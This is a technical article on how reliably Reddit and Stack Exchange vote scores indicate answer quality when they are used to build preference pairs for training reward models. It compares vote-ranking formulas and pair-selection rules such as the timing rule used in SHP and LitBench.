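Gilbert's finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of popular links the first time they were posted shows that ignored links aren't always bad. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, notes that Gilbert studied only r/pics, which may not represent the rest of Reddit. A better title might also explain why a link succeeded later. In a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013), Gilbert reports that most resubmitted links had a new title, but most of these titles kept a majority of the original words. Gilbert concluded that if titles did explain the later success, they probably did so in a subtle way.

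Even videos with very wide appeal often needed more than one submission to become popular on Reddit. Stoddard looked at videos from 2012 that had more than a million views on YouTube and became popular on r/videos, and found that only 59% of them became popular on their first submission. This casts doubt on a claim by Erik Martin, Reddit's general manager at the time, who told Nieman Lab that "the truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem."

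By contrast, *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a survey of research on the site, describes a study of resubmitted pictures that supported the idea that high-quality content "speaks for itself". Both findings can be true if quality largely determines the scores of pictures that people look at, but many pictures are never seen. Overlooked comments are less likely to get a second chance than overlooked pictures, because people rarely repost an answer in the same thread.

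### Answers on Stack Exchange

Preference pairs usually come from answers to a question, and readers can compare several answers on one page, which they can't do with links. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) showed 498 Mechanical Turk workers real questions and answers from Stack Exchange's site for English learners and asked them to pick the best answer to each question. The workers saw two or eight answers in an arbitrary order, and some also saw scores that the researchers had generated at random.

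Because each answer appeared in every position, its average popularity across positions depended mostly on its text. The same answers tended to win whether workers saw two answers or eight. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.74 with scores and 0.58 without. Readers therefore agree to a fair extent about which answers are better, and votes can reflect that agreement if position doesn't affect them.

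On the real site, an answer's position seems to distort its score a great deal. Burghardt and colleagues compared the workers' choices with 790,000 votes cast on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites when two answers were visible. The top answer received almost the same share of the votes on the real site as in the experiment, although the site sorted answers by score and the experiment's order was arbitrary. They concluded that in most threads, position affects popularity more than quality does.

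That conclusion assumes that paid workers and Stack Exchange voters rely on position equally. If the voters know the subject better and rely on position less, some of the top answer's share on the real site must come from its quality. When eight answers were visible, the voters favoured the top answer more strongly than the workers did, which also suggests that quality plays a part.

Vote scores may reflect quality less reliably in long threads than in short ones. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities on questions with 2 to 20 answers. An answer's position on the page and its share of the thread's words were among the best predictors of which answer got the next vote, and they predicted it better as the number of answers grew. A likely reason is that few people read 15 answers carefully before voting, so they use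 position and length as shortcuts. But the top answer may also be the best one, and a longer answer may be more complete. The paper acknowledges that it couldn't fully separate the use of shortcuts from the effect of quality.

### When approval differs from helpfulness or correctness

Music Lab and the studies of Reddit and Stack Exchange test whether a score reflects what the same audience would choose under fairer conditions. To find out whether scores track helpfulness or correctness, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the same voters.

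Burghardt and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score on Stack Exchange and whether the asker accepted it, but this is weak evidence against vote scores. Although askers have usually tried the answer, they relied on its position and length even more than voters did, and the researchers suggest that votes may be the better standard. Differences in traffic between questions could also lower the correlation, since an accepted answer to an obscure question may have fewer votes than an unaccepted answer to a popular one.

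Whether vote scores agree with outside judgements seems to depend on what readers can check for themselves. Any attentive reader can assess whether an answer addresses the question, and Fan and colleagues judged that nearly all the top answers they examined did so fully. But insecure answers on Stack Overflow had higher scores than secure ones. A programmer can run code and see that it works, but insecure code often works just as well until someone attacks it.

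Votes may not measure the quality named on the button. Georgia Tech (2015) summarises research by Bakhshi, Kanuparthy and Shamma on a review site where readers could mark a review as useful, funny or cool. They found that "useful" and "funny" votes were signs of a negative review. A reward model trained on the "useful" votes might therefore give negative reviews higher scores.

If most readers share a mistake, more votes make the result worse. The political theorist Condorcet showed in the 18th century that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a jury grows if jurors judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 101 voters has a 55% chance of picking the correct one of two answers, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With a 45% chance each, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,001 voters.

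This could happen in the dot-counting experiment. In their main analysis, Burghardt and colleagues measured an answer's quality by its distance from the crowd's average guess, and they got similar results when they used the true value. For several pictures, though, the typical guess was some distance from the true number of dots. If people had to pick between the two, most would pick the typical guess because it is closer to their own, and a larger crowd would make that result more certain.

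### Can the highest and lowest scores be trusted?

The evidence from Music Lab and the threshold model might suggest trusting the order of scores at the extremes and ignoring it in the middle. This rule has some support, because large differences in approval survive position bias and herding better than small ones, and Stoddard found few mediocre links among the most popular.

But Music Lab's result describes how songs of a given quality scored, and a developer has to infer quality from the scores. The best songs rarely did badly, but a song at the top wasn't necessarily one of the best. One middling song could finish near the top while another finished near the bottom in the same world. A label that preferred the first song could then be wrong despite the large gap in scores.

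Low scores are also less reliable than high ones, because an answer can have a low score without anyone having disliked it. On Reddit, a score of 1 may belong to a dull comment that 500 people read or to a good one that 5 people read. A score of −15 is stronger evidence of disapproval, since at least 16 people must have voted the comment down. A very high score shows that many people saw the answer and approved of it, though herding may have added to the total.

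Extreme scores also mislead when voters reward something other than the target quality. Suppose 1,000 readers see both a joke and a careful explanation, and 20% upvote the joke while 8% upvote the explanation, giving expected scores of 200 and 80. A label that ranks the joke higher is right if the target is community approval but wrong if the target is helpfulness, and chance would almost never reverse it. Such errors are probably less common on Stack Exchange, which removes overly subjective or argumentative posts, than in subreddits where people come partly to be entertained.

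Errors stated confidently can score equally well on either site if most voters can't recognise them. An answer that repeats a popular misconception in clear prose may outscore a correct but unfamiliar one by hundreds of votes. That pair's label would look like one of the most reliable in the dataset if judged by scores alone.

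## Formulas for ranking items by votes

Some formulas can correct for the uneven way answers collect votes, which brings the ranking closer to the community's actual approval. But no formula that uses only votes can distinguish a popular misconception from a correct answer.

Web developers devised most of these formulas to decide what visitors see first, not to label data. A site can sensibly move a new comment up the page so that people judge it, because the comment can move down again later. A preference label is fixed, so one that favours an answer for being new becomes a lasting error in the training data.

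Suppose a thread has three answers. A has 200 upvotes and 100 downvotes, B has 90 and 10, and C has 10 and none. Their order depends on the formula:

| Formula | A (200 up, 100 down) | B (90 up, 10 down) | C (10 up, 0 down) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | 100 | 80 | 10 | A, B, C |
| Share of upvotes | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 | C, B, A |
| Wilson lower bound, 95% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.72 | B, C, A |
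| Bayesian average, Beta(1,1) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.92 | C, B, A |

### Net score and share of upvotes

The net score is U − D, where U is the number of upvotes and D the number of downvotes. If equal numbers of people saw all three answers, A would have the highest approval rate and would deserve first place. But 300 people voted on A and only 10 on C, perhaps because far more people saw A, and the net score doesn't correct for that. Evan Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, compares an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings to one with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative. The second has the higher net score, 1,000 against 200, although only 55% of its ratings are positive, compared with 60% of the first item's.

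The share of upvotes, U / (U + D), corrects for exposure, because doubling the audience doubles both counts on average. But when an item has few votes, chance can distort its share. C ranks first with only ten votes, and an item with 2 upvotes and no downvotes would rank above one with 100 upvotes and 1 downvote.

The share also ignores people who read an answer and don't vote. Suppose 1,000 people read each of two answers. One gets 300 upvotes and 30 downvotes, and the other gets 50 and 2. The shares are 91% and 96%, so the second answer ranks higher even though six times as many readers upvoted the first. In this case the net scores, 270 and 48, rank the answers correctly by approval rate. Miller points out that many people who find something mediocre won't bother to rate it, and suggests that positive ratings per page view may be more useful for a top-rated list. The Wilson bound and the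 Bayesian average also leave out readers who don't vote.

### The Wilson lower bound

The statistician Edwin B. Wilson published a method in 1927 for estimating a proportion from a small sample. Let p be the observed share of upvotes and n the number of votes. The lower bound is

(p + z²/2n − z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

If a share q of all potential voters would vote an answer up, the observed share in samples of n votes varies around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). Wilson's interval contains every q within z of these standard deviations of the observed share, and the lower bound is the smallest such q.

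For an answer without downvotes, the formula simplifies to n / (n + z²), which for C is 10 / 13.84, or 0.72. If C's true share were 0.72, the standard deviation of the observed share over ten votes would be 0.14, and ten upvotes out of ten would be 1.96 standard deviations above the expected result. C's votes are therefore compatible with a true share well below B's. B has a hundred votes, so its bound of 0.83 is close to its observed share of 0.90. A has the most votes, which mainly makes it more certain that about a third of its voters dislike it.

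Reddit introduced this method for comments in 2009 under the name "best". Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes the explanation that Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, wrote for Reddit's blog. In his example, a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote may rank above one with 40 and 20. Their bounds at z = 1.96 are 0.62 and 0.54. Munroe adds that a comment wrongly placed near the top will quickly get more votes and move to its proper place. This is a good argument for using the bound to order a page, but it doesn't apply to an archived thread, which gets no new votes to correct a mistaken order.

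The Wilson bound also brings back some of the exposure problem that the share of upvotes removes. An answer with 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes gets 0.83, while one with 9 and 1 gets 0.60. If the second had a tenth of the first's audience, the whole difference could come from exposure. When nobody downvotes, the bound is n / (n + z²), which rises with every upvote, so it ranks answers in the same order as their net scores.

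That limits what the bound can add on Stack Overflow, where voters lose some reputation when they downvote and, as Stack Overflow noted, downvotes are probably much rarer than on Reddit. The site kept its net-score order in 2009. It also raised the concern that users would be confused to see an answer with a lower score above one with a higher score, but this concern is about display, so it doesn't apply to labels.

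Some critics say the bound hasn't solved the problem on Reddit either. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that the earliest comments still tend to rank at the top. The developers of Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, object that the method ignores time, so newer comments stay at the bottom, especially in small subreddits. This is plausible because a comment with a single upvote gets a bound of 0.21, which puts it below most established comments, where few readers will see it and give it a second vote.

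After LessWrong, a discussion forum, adopted Reddit's method, a user reported in *New “Best” comment sorting system* that comments with scores of −5 or less sometimes ranked above comments with scores closer to zero. A comment with 10 upvotes and 15 downvotes gets a bound of 0.23, slightly more than the 0.21 for a comment with one upvote and no downvotes. A label based on the bound would therefore mark the first comment as better, even though most of its voters downvoted it.

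### The Bayesian average

The Bayesian approach starts with a belief about an answer's true share before anyone votes, called a prior, and updates it with each vote. The usual prior is a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. An upvote adds 1 to a and a downvote adds 1 to b, so the mean after U upvotes and D downvotes is

(U + a) / (U + D + a + b).

Beta(1,1) treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. *Deriving the Reddit Formula* (Miller, 2015) describes the resulting Bayesian average, (U + 1) / (U + D + 2), as the percentage of upvotes after adding one upvote and one downvote. It is 11/12, or 0.92, for C and 91/102, or 0.89, for B. C ranks above B here because the Bayesian average is a best estimate, and C's is higher. C ranks below B under the Wilson bound, which is deliberately low, because the estimate for C is much less certain.

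The order of B and C also depends on the prior. *Comment ranking algorithms* (2020) gives the example of adding three imaginary votes in each direction. This lowers C to 0.81 and B only to 0.88, so B moves ahead. Even two in each direction would be enough to put B ahead. We therefore can't tell from the votes alone which of the two is better, but A comes last with any of these priors.

*Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) adds a way to choose how cautious the ranking should be. L is how many times worse it is to rank an item too high than too low. Each item is ranked by a value X, chosen so that the probability that the item's true share is below X is 1 / (1 + L). Miller suggests an L of 5, which ranks B (0.86) above C (0.85). With an L of 1, X is the median, and C (0.94) ranks above B (0.89).

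A website has good reason to use a high L, because a bad item at the top wastes many readers' time. In a preference pair, wrongly preferring B is as bad as wrongly preferring C, so L should be 1. A developer who takes labels from a cautious formula will tend to favour answers with more votes, even when the best estimate is that the other answer is better.

Miller suggests that the prior might place an unrated item by a bestselling author above one by an unknown author. That may help a site order items that have no votes yet, but in a preference label it would add to the reputation bias already in the votes. A Beta(1,1) prior avoids adding to that bias but can't correct for it. Without downvotes, it also ranks answers by their number of upvotes, as the Wilson bound does.

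### Front-page scores that fall with age

News sites need to replace old stories even if people liked them. When a post has more upvotes than downvotes, Reddit's "hot" score is

log₁₀(U − D) + (posting time in seconds) / 45,000.

Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times as many net votes to rank equally with one submitted 12.5 hours later. Newer posts start with higher scores, and a post's score doesn't fall as it ages.

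Miller shows that a similar formula follows from a simple model of what visitors want. Visitors get some benefit from a new story they like, lose as much from a new story they dislike, and get nothing from one they have already seen. If they reload the page at random times, the chance that a visitor hasn't yet seen a story falls exponentially with its age. Reddit's constant fits a visitor who loads the site every 5.43 hours on average. The age term thus estimates whether a visitor has seen the story and doesn't measure the story's quality.

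Unlike Reddit's formula, Miller's model also divides the net score by the total number of votes plus 2. Reddit's formula therefore favours posts with many votes, even when a large proportion of those votes are downvotes. If A and B were posts submitted at the same time, Reddit would rank A higher.

Hacker News uses a different kind of decay. Stoddard gives its score as

(U − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties.

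The site applies penalties for its own purposes. *How ranking works* (2013) describes a penalty meant to prevent flame wars by demoting stories with too many comments. The published code multiplies a story's score by the square of its ratio of votes to comments, so a story with 50 votes and 100 comments keeps a quarter of its score. The site's actual rule differs somewhat from the published one.

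Neither formula would be a sound way to correct for a head start in an archived thread. Suppose one answer has 150 net votes and another, posted 25 hours later, has 2. Reddit's formula gives the later answer a permanent bonus of 2 points, which puts it ahead by 2.30 to 2.18. The Hacker News formula corrects too little. After two years, a 25-hour difference in age changes the ratio of the two scores by less than 1%, so the order is almost exactly the order of votes.

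Sites can also help new items by showing them at random. Hacker News tried this, but according to *Randomize HN*, a lot of low-quality material briefly reached the front page. The site settled on having people choose overlooked stories for a second chance. Lerman and Hogg's experiment suggests that votes from random exposure would still be better for labelling.

### Votes divided by expected votes

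A more direct correction divides an item's votes by the number an average item would have received with the same exposure. Miller (2015), in *Ranking News Items With Upvotes*, estimates exposure from age alone. If a site has N users who each load it at random times at an average rate of λ, N(1 − e^(−λt)) of them have seen a story of age t. Dividing the story's upvotes by this number estimates the probability that a user who sees it will upvote it.

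Suppose users load the site every four hours on average. After one hour, 22% have seen a story, and after two hours, 39% have. A one-hour-old story with 20 upvotes then has a higher estimated approval rate than a two-hour-old story with 30, since 20/0.22 is about 90 and 30/0.39 is about 76. To order the page, Miller also multiplies by the probability that a visitor hasn't seen the story. A score used for labelling should omit that last factor.

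This method can correct for a head start while a thread is active, but not once the thread is long over. In the model, the same users keep returning, so after a day or two nearly all of them have seen both stories and the formula again amounts to comparing raw votes. In a real thread, much of the audience may have left before the later answer appeared. The model also does not account for position on the page.

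Dietze and Nakayama proposed a correction for both time and position on Hacker News. Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* develops the idea using the rank and vote count of every story, which a program recorded each minute for several months. On average, the story at the top of the front page received 10.2% of all upvotes on the site, the tenth received 2.4% and the fortieth 0.4%. A story's expected votes in any minute are the share for its rank multiplied by all the upvotes cast on the site in that minute. Adding these up over the story's history gives its total expected votes, and

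upvote rate = actual upvotes / total expected upvotes.

Suppose two stories each get 30 upvotes while the site as a whole gets 300. One is at the top throughout, so its expected total is 30.6 and its upvote rate is 0.98. The other is in tenth place, so its expected total is 7.2 and its rate is 4.2. The second story did far better for its position, even though the net scores are equal.

Social Protocols refines the upvote rate by adding 2.3 to both the actual and the expected votes, which pulls the rates of stories with little data towards 1, the rate of an average story. It also adjusts for fatigue, because a story shown for a long time increasingly reaches people who have already seen it. With this adjustment, 100 expected votes count as about 71. The proposed front-page formula then adds age back in to favour new stories, but a developer making labels can use the upvote rate alone.

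The stories at the top are probably also better, so the 10.2% is too high as a measure of position alone, and using it underrates top stories. Stoddard's regression reduces this problem by estimating story and position effects together. It can also adjust for herding, which the upvote rate does not account for.

### The log score used for Stack Exchange answers

Askell and colleagues used a simpler formula to make their Stack Exchange pairs. They rounded log₂(1 + upvotes) to the nearest whole number and added 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. An answer with negative upvotes got −1, so "upvotes" must mean the net score. They then drew two answers with different log scores from each question and skipped questions where this was impossible.

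| Net score | Log score if not accepted |
|---|---|
| below 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 |
| 22 to 44 | 5 |
| 45 to 89 | 6 |
| 90 to 180 | 7 |

Two unaccepted answers in the same row are tied and can't form a pair. The logarithm alone never changes the order of answers, so only the rounding and the acceptance bonus affect the labels. A, B and C get 7, 6 and 3, which puts them in the same order as their net scores. If the asker had accepted B, it would tie with A at 7 and the two couldn't form a pair.

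Rounding removes many pairs whose order could easily be due to chance. In the cheesecake thread, it would drop the pair with scores of 15 and 14. But the cut-offs are arbitrary. Answers with scores of 11 and 21 are tied, while answers with scores of 10 and 11 make a valid pair. All negative scores are tied, even −1 and −40.

The bonus can reverse the order of votes. For example, an accepted answer with 11 votes scores 5, while an unaccepted one with 21 scores 4. This may improve a label if the asker tested the answer, but it may also reward an answer for arriving early. The log score doesn't correct for exposure. For Reddit, Askell and colleagues didn't use the log score and labelled the comment with more upvotes as better.

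### What the public data allow

Formulas that correct for more distortions need more data. Stoddard notes that even the number of visits to a page wouldn't show how many people saw each item on it. His method relies on item positions recorded during voting, which a developer can't recover from the final scores in an old Reddit thread.

Separate upvote and downvote counts are also hard to get for Reddit. The site used to publish them but altered the numbers to hinder spammers, so Stoddard had to transform the data extensively before using them. Reddit now shows only a single points figure, so the share of upvotes, the Wilson bound and the Bayesian average can't be calculated for its comments. Stack Exchange's public records list individual votes with their dates, so researchers can use these formulas there and roughly reconstruct how answers ranked over time. The records don't include how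 many people read each answer.

| Formula | Data needed | Archived Reddit comments | Stack Exchange public records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | net votes | yes | yes |
| Log score | net votes, accepted mark | without the bonus | yes |
| Share, Wilson bound, Bayesian average | separate upvotes and downvotes | no | yes |
| Votes per estimated viewer | votes while the thread is active, age, visiting rate | no | roughly |
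| Votes divided by expected votes | history of votes and positions | no | roughly |

For most archived Reddit threads, this leaves the net score and the time when each comment was posted.

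## Rules for choosing which pairs to train on

A developer usually can't correct the scores in an archived Reddit thread for exposure, but they can train only on pairs in which exposure is unlikely to explain which answer scored higher. The timing rule does this by keeping a pair only if the higher-scored answer was posted later. Another way is to compare answers posted at about the same time.

### The argument for the timing rule

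Let the earlier answer have S₁ net votes and exposure E₁, and let the later one have S₂ and E₂, so their approval rates are S₁/E₁ and S₂/E₂. Suppose that S₂ is positive and greater than S₁, and that E₂ is no greater than E₁. Then

S₂/E₂ ≥ S₂/E₁ > S₁/E₁.

The first step holds because E₂ is no greater than E₁, and the second holds because S₂ is greater than S₁. So the later answer has the higher approval rate.

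Suppose 1,000 people saw the earlier answer and it has 40 net votes, or 4 per 100 viewers. The later answer has 50 net votes, which is 5 per 100 viewers if 1,000 people also saw it and 12.5 per 100 if only 400 did. The developer doesn't need to know either view count, only which is larger. When both scores are positive, their ratio (here 1.25) is also the smallest possible ratio of the approval rates.

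The argument fails if the higher score is negative. A later answer with a score of −5 from 100 viewers outscores an earlier one with −6 from 1,000, although the later answer's viewers disliked it far more. Requiring a minimum score for the higher-scoring answer avoids this.

If the earlier answer has the higher score, the developer drops the pair rather than reversing the label, because either quality or a head start could explain the lead. This can remove very informative pairs. In the thread about sugar, if the comment with 101 points came first, the rule would drop all three pairs that include it.

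### When the later answer had more exposure

The rule assumes that the earlier answer had at least as much exposure, which seems to be true on average. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of mental health forums, simulated voters who arrived evenly over time and each voted at random among the comments already there. The first 30% of comments on a post received more upvotes than in the simulation, even though the earliest comments were of lower quality and many may have come from bots. Early comments therefore appear to have some advantage beyond their extra time on the page. However, *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that posting early does not by itself guarantee a high score.

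But the timing rule keeps only pairs in which the later answer won, and unusual exposure is one reason a later answer wins. Suppose the later answer had more exposure in 100 of 1,000 pairs and won 70 of these, and that it won 270 of the other 900. The rule keeps 340 pairs, and the assumption that the later answer had no more exposure is false in 21% of them, compared with 10% of all pairs. Some of those 70 labels may still be right, but the argument no longer supports them.

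The timing rule can mislabel a pair when the later answer sits higher on the page during a late surge of traffic. A surge alone does not break the assumption, because both answers are on the page when the new readers arrive. Suppose 100 people see answer A before B appears. B then reaches the top, 2,000 visitors arrive and read it, and half of them scroll down to A. If A earns 6 votes per 100 viewers and B earns 4, the final scores are 66 for A and 80 for B, and the timing rule keeps the pair with the wrong label.

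A new comment can reach the top on Reddit with very few votes. The Wilson bound for a comment with 5 upvotes and no downvotes is 0.57, which ranks it above an older comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, at 0.54. Reddit sorts a comment only against others with the same parent, as Glenski and Weninger explain, so a reply's visibility also depends on its parent's rank. A late reply to the top comment may have far more readers than an early reply to an obscure one. Developers can avoid this difference in parent visibility by pairing only comments that answer the same post or comment.

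The timing rule works better for comments within one thread than for separate posts, because posting time is a poorer guide to exposure for links on a front page. A link's starting position on Hacker News depends partly on luck, and Stoddard found that this position strongly affects the link's final score.

A surge can also bring in voters with different tastes. Suppose 200 regulars see only the earlier answer and 20% upvote it, which gives it 40 votes. Then 2,000 visitors see both answers, and 2% upvote the earlier one while 5% upvote the later one. The later answer wins by 100 to 80. Its approval rate among the people who saw it is also higher (5% against 3.6%), so the argument holds, but the label reflects what the visitors preferred, because the regulars never saw the later answer.

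Herding usually favours the earlier answer, which already displays a score when the later one appears with none. A later answer that wins has overcome this disadvantage too. However, the experiments with random votes suggest that chance votes can favour the later answer. A lucky first upvote could carry it past a slightly better one, and a stray downvote could hide the earlier answer from most readers, giving the later one more exposure.

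### How Stanford applied the rule

Stanford used the timing rule to build SHP's 385,563 pairs, each made of two comments that reply directly to the same post. The pairs come from 18 subreddits that each had at least 100,000 subscribers. Stanford chose subreddits where posts ask a question or give an instruction, members value helpful responses, and responses rest on more than personal experience. The number of pairs per subreddit ranges from 3,041 for questions about social science to 62,888 for questions to engineers. Engineering, cooking and baking together make up 42% of the dataset.

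Stanford required a score of at least 10 for each post and at least 2 for each comment, which means at least one net upvote. It also left out edited posts, and comments by moderators, deleted users or the person who wrote the post. The minimum for comments rules out pairs whose winning comment has a negative score. It also removes comments with a score of 1, which may have had no readers. However, it means that voters liked even the losing comment in every pair, on balance. The pairs therefore contain few really bad answers, though a reward model trained on them will have to score some that a chatbot writes.

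Stanford started with the 1,000 highest-scored posts in each subreddit and used Reddit's search to find up to 25 similar posts for each, collecting up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. Popular threads have more votes, so chance affects their scores less. But they are probably also the most likely to have reached Reddit's front page, where a late surge can break the rule's assumption.

The dataset's documentation states the timing rule backwards in one place. Its first criterion for preferring comment A to comment B is that A "was written no later than B" and has a higher score. This should almost certainly read "no earlier than", because the same page explains elsewhere that a higher score is informative only if A came after B. The page also defines the field seconds_difference as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the other, and says this is never negative. Someone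 who followed the criterion literally would keep the pairs that a head start can explain and discard the rest. Each pair includes both posting times, so users can check the order themselves.

### Limits on pairs per post

A few long threads can dominate a dataset, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of comments. Stanford collected at most 50 comments per post, but even 50 comments make 1,225 pairs, as many as 245 threads with five pairs each.

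The timing rule can make the repetition worse. If the last of 50 comments has the highest score, it wins 49 pairs. The reward model trains on that comment 49 times, always as the better answer, and may memorise it without learning what readers liked about it. Stanford warns that this kind of overfitting happens easily and suggests making fewer passes over the data and limiting the number of pairs per post. It also put all the pairs from a post into the same part of the dataset, so memorising comments in training can't raise a model's test score.

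Stanford tried a limit of five pairs per post on its cooking data and also removed pairs in which the higher score was less than twice the lower. The resulting model was more accurate on test pairs in which the higher score was less than 3.5 times the lower. Because both changes were made at once, the experiment can't show how much the limit contributed.

### How LitBench chose its pairs

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) applied the timing rule to fiction in *LitBench*. Their data come from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where one person posts a story idea and others reply with stories. They wanted a reward model that could judge creative writing, which has no answer key, and a test of how well such models' judgments match readers'.

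They first removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words, or more than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They then paired stories written for the same prompt, requiring the winner to be the later story and to lead by at least 25% of its own upvotes. If the loser has 10 upvotes, the winner needs at least 14, since 13 would give a margin of only 23%.

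In the pairs that remained after these steps, the preferred story was longer 65.25% of the time, so a model could do fairly well by counting words. To prevent this, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until the distribution was symmetrical. For every pair in which the preferred story is about 200 words longer, there should then be one in which it is about 200 words shorter, so always picking the longer story is right only half the time.

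If the winner is longer in about 65% of pairs and shorter in 35%, length balancing can keep at most about 70% of the pairs, because each pair with a longer winner must be matched by one with a shorter winner. Balancing also changes what the labels measure. We can't tell from the votes whether readers upvote long stories because more happens in them, in which case balancing removes a real part of community approval, or because length looks impressive, in which case it removes an error.

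After all the steps, the training set had 43,827 pairs made from 50,309 stories. Each story appeared in fewer than two pairs on average, which limits the repetition that Stanford warned about. The test set had 2,480 pairs, all from 2023 or later, and every training story was older.

### What happened without the filters

Fein and colleagues also trained the same small model, with about a billion parameters, on two larger sets with fewer filters. Without the timing rule, its accuracy on the LitBench test levelled off at about 65%. With the timing rule but without length balancing, it levelled off at about 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. The same model was more accurate when trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs.

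The larger sets had about 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, or 9 and 24 times as many as the filtered set, but the extra data did not make up for weaker selection. With 2,480 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about one percentage point, so the gap between 65% and 70% is unlikely to come from the choice of test pairs.

It is less clear how much of the five-point gap comes from timing, because the two sets also differ in size and in whether they require a minimum number of upvotes. As Fein and colleagues describe them, the set without the timing rule kept the minimum of 10 upvotes and had 395,000 pairs, while the set with the timing rule had no such minimum and 1.03 million pairs. The gap understates the value of the timing rule if the minimum helps, and overstates it if the additional pairs help.

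A more serious objection is that the test set went through the same filters as the LitBench training set. In pairs chosen without the timing rule, the earlier story probably wins most of the time, so a model trained on them may learn to favour whatever is typical of early stories. The later story wins every pair in the test, so that preference would lower the model's accuracy. The model could therefore judge stories as well as one trained on the filtered pairs and still score lower, because its training pairs had a different bias.

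A preference for long stories also lowers test accuracy a lot, because the better story is shorter in half of the test pairs. The same preference would help on pairs that aren't balanced for length. The experiment shows that models do better on pairs like LitBench's when they train on similar pairs, but it doesn't establish that the filtered labels are closer to what readers think.

A fairer test would have new readers compare the stories without seeing the scores or posting times, then measure how well each of the three models agrees with them. Fein and colleagues ran a study with human readers, but used it to check their finished model, not to compare the ways of choosing pairs.

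### Traits of late comments

The timing rule keeps only pairs in which the preferred answer is also the later one. A reward model can therefore match every training label by learning to recognise later comments rather than better ones. This drawback follows from the rule's definition, but the studies described here don't measure it.

Late comments probably differ from early ones. Their writers can read the thread first, so they may correct an earlier answer, mention that nobody has raised some point, or skip basics that someone else has covered. These habits may help someone reading the whole thread. They make little sense in a chatbot's answer, which stands alone, but a reward model could still learn to score them higher. Some traits of early comments, such as those of the automatic messages in the mental health forums, should lower a comment's score.

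Length may be one of these traits. A long story takes more time to write, so its author tends to post later, and the timing rule then makes the later story the winner. Part of the 65.25% in LitBench could therefore come from the rule rather than readers' preferences. Comparing the share of longer winners before and after applying the rule would help settle this.

Developers could check for the general problem by giving the trained model pairs of answers with equal scores. If it usually prefers the later answer, it has probably learned some traits of late comments. This check isn't conclusive, because a late answer with the same score as an early one may have a higher approval rate. Answers posted a few minutes apart would make a better test, since they should have had nearly the same exposure.

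### Comparing answers posted at about the same time

The alternative is to pair answers posted at about the same time and treat the higher-scoring one as preferred, whichever was posted first. Researchers used this approach to study popularity before anyone used it to train chatbots. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) ranked comments within sets of ten consecutive comments from a short stretch of one discussion. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) compared Reddit posts from the same community and about the same time, because expected scores vary by the hour and over the years.

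At Microsoft Research, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to chatbots in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. Their model, DialogRPT, ranks possible replies in a conversation. They compared only replies to the same post or comment, written no more than an hour apart, and required a minimum gap in both score and percentile rank. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could be used only as the worse reply in a pair, so unlike SHP, their data include replies that voters disliked.

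The full training set had 133 million pairs from Reddit discussions in 2011 and 2012. Votes determined the label for 40.7 million of them. The other labels depended on how many direct replies a comment received, how long the conversation continued, or whether a reply was the real one.

An invented thread shows how the two approaches differ. Comment A is posted at 12:00 and ends with a score of 40, B at 12:20 with 60, C at 12:50 with 15, and D at 17:00 with 45.

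| Pair | Higher score | Timing rule | One-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, later | keeps | keeps |
| A and C | A, earlier | drops | keeps |
| A and D | D, later | keeps | drops |
| B and C | B, earlier | drops | keeps |
| B and D | B, earlier | drops | drops |
| C and D | D, later | keeps | drops |

Each approach keeps three pairs, but they have only one in common. The timing rule excludes B's large lead over C because B came half an hour earlier. The one-hour window excludes D, which overtook A despite a five-hour delay and so provides some of the best evidence of quality in the thread.

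With the window, either the earlier or the later comment can win, so a model gains less from recognising late comments. The earlier comment still benefits from its head start. Suppose half of a thread's remaining audience arrives every two hours. A comment posted an hour after the start misses 29% of the audience, so it needs an approval rate 41% higher to tie with a comment posted at the start. An hour is therefore too long a window for a busy thread, though it makes little difference in one that collects votes for a month. Pairing consecutive comments, as in *Talking to the crowd*, adapts better to the thread's pace.

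Within the window, a developer could reduce the remaining bias by keeping as many pairs won by the earlier post as by the later one, much as LitBench balances length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that visibility and social influence may still differ within their matched pairs. To reduce these differences, they had five people judge each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies under controlled conditions.

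In their results, a rule based on length alone predicted which reply had the higher vote score 53.1% of the time, compared with 65.25% in LitBench. This gap is consistent with the timing rule adding to length bias, but it is weak evidence because length may matter more in stories than in short replies.

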